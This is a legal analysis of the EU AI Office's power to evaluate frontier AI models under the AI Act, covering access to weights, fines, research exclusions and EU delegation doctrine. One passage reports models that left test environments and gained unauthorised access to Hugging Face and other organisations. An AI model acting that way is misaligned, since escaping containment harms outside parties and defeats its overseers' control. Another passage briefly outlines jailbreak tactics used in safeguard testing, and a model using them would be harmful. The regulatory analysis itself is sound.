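# Legal and institutional limits on a central EU regulator's power to evaluate frontier AI models

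## Who oversees frontier AI models in the EU

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a single trained program that can write software, answer questions about law or chemistry, summarise documents and do many other jobs its developer never specifically planned for. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that make these models through its AI Office. The office's powers come from the Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, but it could not enforce the rules on models until 2 August 2026. Before then it could only deal with companies informally, and now it can compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

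Whether this arrangement can work depends on what a central EU body may lawfully decide and whether it can acquire the expertise to decide well.

EU law limits the delegation of decision-making power to bodies that the EU's founding treaties do not name. The best-known limit is the Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 judgment, under which such bodies may receive clearly defined powers but not wide discretion over policy. The treaties do name the Commission, so these limits do not prevent the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, from holding its current powers. They would matter if the EU moved those powers to a separate agency or let outsiders take the Office's decisions. The shortage of expertise is a problem whichever body holds these powers.

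### What evaluating a model involves

Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, what risks it poses and whether its provider meets its legal duties. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market.

Much of the work consists of capability tests, in which evaluators set the model tasks and score the results. To test for a dangerous ability, they use a stand-in for the harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw on an isolated computer. The score depends a good deal on the evaluators' effort. A model given tools, a careful prompt and several attempts often does far better than the same model answering once, so a low score can result from inadequate testing as well as from a lack of ability.

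Evaluators also test safeguards. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block some of what gets through. Evaluators try to get around these safeguards by rephrasing a forbidden request, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces or pressing the model repeatedly over a long conversation, and they record how much effort it takes. A model with a dangerous ability may still be acceptable if its safeguards work, so evaluators can conclude little from a capability score alone.

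Evaluators can also read the provider's own test reports and risk assessments and check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. For example, they can ask whether the company tested the version it released and whether it set the pass mark before seeing the score. This is the cheapest kind of evaluation and requires no access to the model, but it is only as reliable as the provider's documents.

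Providers of the most capable models must already evaluate and adversarially test them, assess risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*). A regulator still has reasons not to rely on their reports alone. The provider chooses the tests and loses money if the model fails them. Even honest teams with different tools can get quite different results from one model, and a regulator cannot compare companies that each use their own tests. New ways around safeguards also turn up after release, when the provider's original report is already out of date.

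A decent argument against independent testing is that the provider knows its model best and usually has more engineers and computing power than any public authority. A clumsy official test could be worse than the report it was supposed to check, and it would carry more authority. Independent testing is therefore worth having only if the tester is good at it. The EU's lawmakers appear to have accepted this, writing in the Act's preamble that enforcement requires a framework able to "build up central expertise at Union level" (*Recital 148*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

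### Which models the law covers

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to "frontier model", a term it does not use, is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Systemic risk is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread at scale to products built on the model.

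The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A chip performing a thousand trillion such steps a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total. The second is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria for designation, in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of the model's parameters, the quality or size of its training data and the computation used to train it.

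The threshold was meant to capture "the most advanced models" of the day, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which noted that only a handful of companies then made them. It tracks the frontier only loosely because it stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model that crossed 10^25 three years ago still falls under the presumption, although nobody would now call it a frontier model. The threshold can also miss capable models. Novelli and colleagues warned that it was ageing quickly because smaller models were becoming more capable.

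Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company above the threshold may try to show from its model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Novelli and colleagues expected the hardest disputes to come from companies below the threshold whose models the Commission designates anyway. They pointed to Zalando and Amazon, which challenged in court their classification as very large platforms under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. A company with enough money could use such a case to delay the stricter duties. The Commission may therefore have to defend in court its technical judgement about which models to supervise.

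### The EU's institutions and its kinds of body

The EU's member states created its institutions and set their powers in agreements called the Treaties. The Commission proposes laws and enforces some of them. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected European Parliament jointly amend and adopt the proposed laws. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and can annul acts of the other institutions. A regulation is an EU law that applies in every member state without a national statute to carry it out.

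The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the most recent amendment to the AI Act. Its legal basis, stated in its opening pages, is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of its internal market. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal, which is fast for EU legislation.

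Parliament and the Council can also authorise the Commission to adjust details of a law, such as the 10^25 threshold, through "delegated acts". Either institution can block a change by objecting within three months. Delegated acts are separate from the delegation problem described above, because they give power to the Commission under an express Treaty rule.

Several kinds of body carry out EU law. One is the Commission service, which is a department of the Commission. It has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract or go to court in its own name, and its officials answer to the commissioners. For example, the Directorate-General for Competition is a Commission service that investigates cartels, but the Commission imposes the fines.

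An EU agency is a separate legal person set up by EU legislation, with its own director, management board and budget. One example is the European Medicines Agency in Amsterdam, which assesses new medicines.

An executive agency has the narrower role of managing spending programmes. The European Research Council Executive Agency, for instance, handles grants to scientists. The Commission sets up executive agencies under Regulation 58/2003 and can also close them. They have legal personality but no enforcement powers over companies, and the Commission may not give them tasks that involve political choices. The Commission therefore could not turn the AI Office into an executive agency and have it keep enforcing rules against AI companies. Moving that work out of the Commission would mean giving it to an EU agency, which requires legislation.

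### Where the AI Office sits

The AI Office is a service of the European Commission, which created it before the AI Act became law. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024. It placed the AI Office inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department for digital policy, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The decision gave the AI Office no separate budget. Officials were to come from the department's existing or redeployed staff, and operating money from an existing digital spending programme.

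The AI Office's tasks under the decision include developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, conducting evaluations, investigating possible infringements and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions. It must also support the take-up of AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness, so it both promotes the industry and helps to regulate it. According to the European Commission's page about the office, it has more than 125 staff and includes a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" alongside the units for compliance and AI safety.

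Article 88 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act's definitions treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so an order from the AI Office to a provider is legally an order from the Commission.

Lawmakers could have chosen a different arrangement. Novelli and colleagues described three designs: a department within the Commission, an agency at arm's length from it, or a combination in which a department works with one or more agencies. A department gives the Commission the most control. They preferred the combination because they considered it the most robust. They based their argument on research into how EU bodies behave, since in 2024 there was no experience of enforcing AI rules.

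### How the work divides between the AI Office and national authorities

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained program, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The Commission alone supervises models. National regulators were mainly responsible for systems. In *The EU AI Act* (2024), the law firm Orrick expected them to carry out most investigations under the Act.

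Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight entries out of 27 in March 2026. National representatives also sit on the European AI Board, which coordinates and advises but does not enforce.

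Regulation 2026/1744 moved part of this work to the centre. Under the new Article 75, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the AI Office has exclusive competence over systems whose provider also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. It has the same competence over AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. For systems built on a group's own models, there are exceptions where a specialised regulator already exists or the use is sensitive:

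- AI in products under EU product-safety laws
- critical infrastructure
- systems that financial institutions, law enforcement or border authorities provide
- the administration of justice

When a company trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it, the AI Office now supervises both. If an unrelated firm builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If that authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant. If a national authority suspects that the company's own chatbot breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

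For the systems under its control, the AI Office can inspect business premises, order access to a system, accept binding commitments and impose fines. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase those fines. Member states also influenced how freely the AI Office may act. An early Council draft required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but a later draft only allowed it to, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported. The final text uses "may", which gives the AI Office discretion, the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing competing aims. That discretion would be difficult to transfer if enforcement ever moved to an agency.

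The amendment already requires the Commission to delegate one kind of testing. Some high-risk systems need an independent assessment before sale, and where such a system falls to the AI Office, the Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, the assessment organisations that national authorities have approved. They act on the Commission's behalf, and it can withdraw the task immediately if they do it badly. This applies only to systems, and the amendment did not change the Commission's powers over models in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act.

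## The power to evaluate a model under the AI Act

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act cover the Commission's powers to supervise and investigate general-purpose models, and Article 101 covers fines. With these powers, the AI Office can ask a provider for documents, test its model, request changes and prepare a fine. These steps are increasingly intrusive, but the AI Office can skip some of them.

### Asking for information

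An investigation can begin in several ways. Article 89 allows the AI Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers (the law firm CMS, 2024). A company that builds products on another company's model can complain about that model's provider. Under Article 88, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work (ai-act-law.eu). The Scientific Panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which must include reasons and the relevant facts (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

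The first formal step is usually an information request. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that providers must already keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. These documents include a summary of the training data and, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk, technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document how they test for those risks and reduce them. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

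The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting information, access to a model, or changes to it. The dialogue is always optional, and the Act sets no agenda or time limit for it. Before an evaluation, the AI Office can use it to ask about the provider's internal tests and safeguards, which may save both sides a good deal of work.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes less formal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with its formal powers held in reserve for cases where dialogue is not enough. This approach is sensible when a provider has misunderstood a duty, but it works less well when the provider has something to hide, because the provider decides how much to disclose in a dialogue.

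### When the AI Office may test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level. The article gives an alert from the Scientific Panel as an example of what can prompt such an investigation, but the AI Office can start one without an alert.

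The choice of ground could matter in court. A provider facing a compliance evaluation can argue that the AI Office never asked for the missing information, or that the answers it received were sufficient. The systemic-risk ground requires neither a prior request nor insufficient answers, so the AI Office has good reason to rely on it whenever a model falls into the systemic-risk category.

Either way, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board of national representatives. The Board's opinion does not bind the Office, but the provider would have an easy procedural argument against an evaluation done without consultation.

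The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the Scientific Panel or elsewhere, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The experts run the tests, but the Commission still decides on measures and fines, which limits any delegation problem.

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, and paying customers use the same kind of access. API access is enough for many capability tests, but the provider may filter what passes between the evaluator and the model, and it can see every question. Source code is the program text developers write to train and run the model.

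The article does not mention the model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what the model learned in training. This omission matters because evaluators who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then measure what it can do without its safeguards. Evaluators with only a customer's access have to get past the safeguards from outside, and failing to do so proves little about what the model could do without them.

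### The procedural rules of July 2026

The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July, thirteen days before its enforcement powers began. The regulation sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work, and it settled the question of model weights, at least on paper. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the Commission had its enforcement powers for about a week before the procedure for using them was in force.

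The regulation lists what the Commission may ask for:

- access through an API
- the internal access that the provider's own employees have
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure on which the provider hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot demand a model's weights for a test it could run through an ordinary customer account. It must request access by a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and performance for the connection. Without such a minimum, a provider could formally comply with a request and still ruin the evaluation by offering a connection so slow that a large set of tests would take months.

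The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions and train the next version of the model to do well on them.

The rules on experts deal mainly with conflicts of interest. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's information security. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably unavoidable, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one.

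The Commission usually appoints experts through an open call for applications, from which it can build a standing list. It can also buy the work through public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Providers can object to an expert, but no one has to act on the objection. The Commission may end the appointment because of an objection only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. A weaker standard would have let providers stall an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

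### Requesting changes to a model

After an evaluation, or sometimes without one, the Commission can request measures from a provider under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out documentation duties and require foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It can also ask the provider to take steps to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined.

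The Commission's power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which sets the special duties for models with systemic risk. For those models, the Commission can request risk-reducing measures only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. So if a frontier model's provider has poor cybersecurity, the Commission cannot use the compliance power to order an improvement. It can evaluate the model first, or fine the provider under Article 101, which covers any breach of the relevant rules.

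Withdrawal is the harshest measure but has the fewest conditions. The article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", and does not say that an evaluation must come first. However, because EU measures must be proportionate, a court would surely expect strong evidence before accepting that a company had to take its main product off the EU market.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to competition law, where companies often promise to change their conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. This would be much quicker for the AI Office than a contested decision, but there would be no ruling on what the law required.

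### Fines and rights of defence

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine of 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same ceiling applies to four kinds of conduct:

- breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- failing to answer an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
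- failing to comply with a measure under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation

Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for refusing information or access, though Lawfare wrongly gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. Those figures appear in Article 99, which deals with false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The mistake matters because a lower maximum would give a company with damaging test results a reason to withhold them, since it would risk 1% of its turnover instead of 3%. Under the actual text, the maximum is the same in both cases, although the Commission must still take account of the gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the fine.

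The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It has to consider any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in the industry's code of practice, which helps providers show compliance.

Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the Commission's procedural rules, the provider has at least 21 days to reply and can write up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. That is little time and space for a dispute over how to interpret thousands of test results, but the Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons.

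The provider can also see the Commission's file, though much of it only through outside representatives. Its own staff receive the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read other documents in full, under terms that forbid them to share the contents with the provider. The Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would do more harm than good to the parties' interests. The internal correspondence of the Commission and the Scientific Panel stays confidential, so a provider could find it hard to learn how the panel's members disagreed about its model.

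For steps other than fines, Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. These include the right to be given reasons for a decision and, except in urgent cases, to be heard before the authority makes it. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act describes these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own rights are insufficient.

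The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, but cannot replace them with milder ones. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

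### Losing on legal form

The Commission can use the wrong legal instrument even when it has the power to act. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay an annual fee for their supervision, based partly on how many users they have. The Commission put its method for counting users in the individual decisions that set each platform's fee, and Meta and TikTok sued.

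In September 2025 the General Court, the EU court that hears such cases first, annulled the decisions setting both companies' fees for 2023. It held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee and that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block. The Court kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method in the proper form. The Commission lost even though it had the power to charge the fee and the case did not involve delegation to agencies.

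The AI Act's procedural rules could face a similar challenge because they are an implementing act, which may fill in the details of a law but may not add essential elements. However, Article 92 authorises the Commission to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations, and listing the weights as one form of access fits that description quite well.

The European Commission's power to take interim measures is harder to defend. Article 5(3) of the Commission's rules lets it act before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. The Commission may then stop the provider from making its model available. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act do not expressly grant this power, whereas Parliament and the Council wrote interim measures into the Digital Services Act itself.

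The Commission would answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the new rule only changes when it can do so. That argument is reasonable, but a provider whose model is taken off the market after only a preliminary assessment will have a strong incentive to challenge it in court. The first urgent order may therefore lead to a case about legal form at the time when such a dispute would most harm the Commission.

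### Premises, foreign companies and older models

The articles on models give the Commission no power to inspect a provider's premises or compel interviews with its employees. CMS observed in 2024 that the AI Office lacked the investigative tools that the Commission has under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology companies. The 2026 procedural rules do not add such powers. Access to hosting infrastructure lets evaluators examine where and how a model runs, but not search an office for internal messages about a failed safety test.

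The AI Office might try to rely on its general power to take "necessary actions". This seems a weak basis, because EU courts require a clear legal foundation for intrusions into business premises. A better route may be the 2026 amendment, which allows inspections concerning the AI systems under the AI Office's control. Most frontier developers sell a chatbot built on their own model, so an inspection concerning the chatbot could bring officials to the same building and engineers as one concerning the model. Whether they could then use what they found in a case about the model is likely to be disputed.

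The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms. Much of the evaluation can also be done remotely, since an evaluator in Brussels can test a model running in California. But even if the Commission had inspection powers, it could not send officials into an American office without permission from the United States.

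Collecting a fine from a company with few assets in Europe could be difficult too. Losing access to the EU market is a stronger threat, but it works only if the company values that market. Withdrawing a model from the market also achieves little once users have downloaded its weights, because the provider cannot take back the copies.

Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into line with the rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Frontier models become outdated quickly, which makes this temporary gap less important for current risks.

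### Research, testing and models that stay in the laboratory

A provider may object that the Act does not apply to the activity, relying on two exclusions in *Article 2* (Future of Life Institute). Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer specifically makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, which includes first use by the developer itself. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

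The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. According to Recital 25 in the Institute's edition, the exclusion also covers research aimed at a product, so it protects commercial laboratories as well as universities.

These exclusions sensibly let a company train and test a model without first completing the paperwork for selling it. But a company can also use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He is concerned that the models companies keep to themselves are often their most capable,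 and that companies may use them to develop still stronger ones.

On a plain reading, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not apply to a model that its developer keeps in-house, because they cover only providers that place such models on the market. The Act covers AI systems more broadly, including those that a developer puts into service for its own use in the EU.

Pistillo uses this difference to argue that the Act's rules on models should cover internal models. A model needs tools and permissions before it can do useful work, and adding them turns it into an AI system. A company that starts using that system itself puts it into service. Under Recital 97, a provider that integrates its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The rules on models would then apply, even if no customer has ever used the model.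 Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover weak internal systems but not those built on the most powerful models.

The point about odd results has some force, but the argument's crucial step depends on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, a principle that Pistillo himself uses to dismiss another recital that would widen the research exemption. Recital 97 also states that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In addition, the definition of putting a system into service refers to own use "in the Union". An American company that uses a model only in its American offices could therefore argue that it has not put a system into service, although Pistillo argues that the Act may still apply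 if staff in Europe use the system or its output.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. He takes "specifically" and "sole purpose" to mean that a developer must build and use the model only for science. To separate science from product development, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it involves less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. The AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study how misbehaviour arises. Improving the training process for a company's next product would count as product development. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

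The Commission has a stronger case for regulating how a provider developed a model that it later sold than for regulating an experiment with a model that never went on sale. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice applies that duty to the model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The AI Office can reasonably ask how a company contained and tested a model that Europeans now use.

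### The first requests and the summer incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In competition law, a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without risking a fine. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so a provider that relied on the title could be fined.

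Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in two speeches in October. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

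OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic also said that summer that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, as the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records.

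Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. Those who doubt it point out that both occurred during testing, which Article 2(8) excludes. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes does reach the real world, but nobody planned its escape as a trial. The doubters can add that victims would still have some protection, because Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law, and national laws against hacking still apply.

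The argument that the AI Act covers the incidents focuses on what the companies should have done beforehand. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a provider's duty to assess and reduce risk starts during development, and an escape is evidence that the provider did not fulfil it.

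If a model involved in the incidents was already on the EU market, Article 2(8) does little to protect its provider, because it excludes only activity before that point. If the model was an unreleased prototype, the Commission would need an argument like Pistillo's about internal use, or would have to show that the provider neglected a duty attached to a model it later sold. The Commission's safest course is probably to investigate how the companies manage the risks of the models they sell and to use the incidents as evidence of poor practice. It would then not have to prove that the Act regulates the tests themselves.

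A provider that refuses to answer an information request takes a risk, even if it has a good argument about scope. Failure to comply is a separate ground for a fine, so a company that misreads Article 2(8) could be fined for refusing, whatever the Commission concludes about the incident.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Euronews had already called the matter an investigation in October, which is consistent with the spokesperson's statement because the procedural rules let the Commission use its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. The statement implies that the Commission had not yet demanded access to either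 company's models in this matter, and so had not used its power to evaluate them.

If the Commission opened proceedings in December or January, it would roughly match its pace under the Digital Services Act. According to Lawfare, that act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023 and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. If the Commission eventually fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer incidents, the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which would then have to decide how far the research exclusion extends.

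## Delegation: what EU law lets an agency decide

The limits on delegation apply when a body the Treaties do not name receives the power to take binding decisions. A binding decision changes what a company must do, may sell or has to pay, and the company can challenge it in court.

The Commission's delegated and implementing acts fall outside these limits because the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for them. Under Article 290, a law that authorises delegated acts must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. Article 291 leaves member states to carry out EU law, but when uniform conditions are needed, implementing powers go to the Commission or, in special cases, to the Council. Neither article mentions agencies, and no other article sets out what an agency may decide, so the limits come almost entirely from court judgments.

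Expert advice is not delegation either, because the adviser decides nothing. The Commission may reject a scientific committee's finding that a product is safe, and a company that objects to the outcome sues the Commission. In practice, advice can carry nearly as much weight as a decision. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, describes how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and its sister agencies draft technical standards that the Commission then adopts under Articles 290 and 291. The procedure leaves the Commission little freedom to depart from the draft, although the rules are legally its own.

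### Meroni: levies on scrap metal

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, was short of scrap metal, and imported scrap cost more than scrap from its own members. The Community's executive, the High Authority, made all steel companies share the extra cost of imports to keep the internal price from rising to the import price. Two private-law bodies ran the scheme and worked out what each company owed.

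Two medium-sized Italian steel companies, both named Meroni, did not pay, and the High Authority issued enforceable decisions against them (cases 9/56 and 10/56). They asked the Court to annul the decisions because nobody had properly explained how the Brussels bodies had calculated the sums. They also complained of discrimination. Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, found in the Court's archives that this complaint reflected small producers' belief that big Italian steelmakers dominated the Brussels bodies, which would mean that their larger competitors were helping to set their bills.

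The High Authority defended itself badly. It first argued that it took the bodies' figures "without being able to add anything thereto", and that explaining them would interfere with someone else's powers. That would have left a company nowhere to challenge the levy, since it could not sue the Brussels bodies and the High Authority disclaimed responsibility for their calculations. After the law professor Alberto Trabucchi joined its legal team, the High Authority argued instead that the bodies merely applied criteria it had already laid down. The Court barely considered this second argument. Patrin leaves open whether the case would have ended differently had the High Authority begun with it.

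In June 1958 the Court annulled both decisions. It could have done so for the missing reasons alone, but it also ruled on what an institution may delegate at all. Its Advocate General, who gives the judges a non-binding opinion before they rule, had objected only to the companies' lack of legal protection. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, because a body that applies someone else's criteria changes little about the outcome. An institution may not delegate a wide discretion to make economic policy, because the other body's choices then replace its own, which the Court called an "actual transfer of responsibility".

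The Court reasoned that the balance of powers the Treaty set up among particular institutions was a guarantee for the companies subject to those powers. An institution that delegated wide discretion to an outside body would make that guarantee ineffective.

The judgment yields these conditions:

- An institution can delegate only powers that it has itself, and the same duties go with them, including the duty to give reasons and to submit to court review.
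- It must delegate expressly. Nobody may presume a delegation.
- The powers must be executive and clearly defined.
- The institution must set objective criteria against which a court can strictly review how the other body uses the powers.
- The other body must not receive a wide margin of discretion over policy.
- A right to refuse approval does not rescue a delegation that breaks the rule on discretion. The High Authority had kept such a right, and the Court found it insufficient.

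None of the parties had argued about the balance of powers, and according to Patrin, the idea appears nowhere in the case file before the judgment. Her findings support the scholars who think the case was really about legal protection. If the problem in 1958 was that companies had nowhere to complain, there is much less reason to apply the doctrine to a modern agency that companies can sue.

### Romano: acts with the force of law

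In Romano (case 98/80), the Court held in 1981 that the Council could not empower a committee of national officials to adopt acts "having the force of law". Belgium had reduced a migrant worker's Belgian pension to take account of his Italian one, and the amount depended on the exchange rate. The committee, the Administrative Commission on Social Security for Migrant Workers, had adopted a decision on which rate to apply. Under the ruling, its decisions could help the pension authorities but not bind them.

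The Court reasoned partly that the Treaty of the time gave people no clear way to challenge an act of a body like this. That reason has weakened since 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty rewrote Article 263 to expressly allow the EU courts to review the acts of agencies.

For years, though, lawyers read the two judgments together and strictly. They took *Meroni* to rule out discretion and *Romano* to rule out general rules. According to *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), people concluded that an EU agency could have no discretionary powers at all.

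### Article 114 and the cybersecurity agency

Parliament and the Council also need a Treaty article that allows them to create an agency. They usually rely on Article 114, which provides for "the approximation" of national laws and is the legal basis of the AI Act's 2026 amendment. The obvious objection is that creating an agency does not approximate any laws.

The United Kingdom challenged the legal basis for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which lawmakers created in 2004 to advise and assist (C-217/04). It argued that they should have used what is now Article 352, which covers cases where the Treaties provide no specific power and requires every member state to agree. The Court rejected the challenge in 2006. It held that lawmakers may set up a body to support harmonisation where common rules alone would be hard to apply uniformly, as long as the body's tasks are closely linked to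 the subject of those rules. ENISA met this condition because its advice fitted into existing EU laws on electronic communications.

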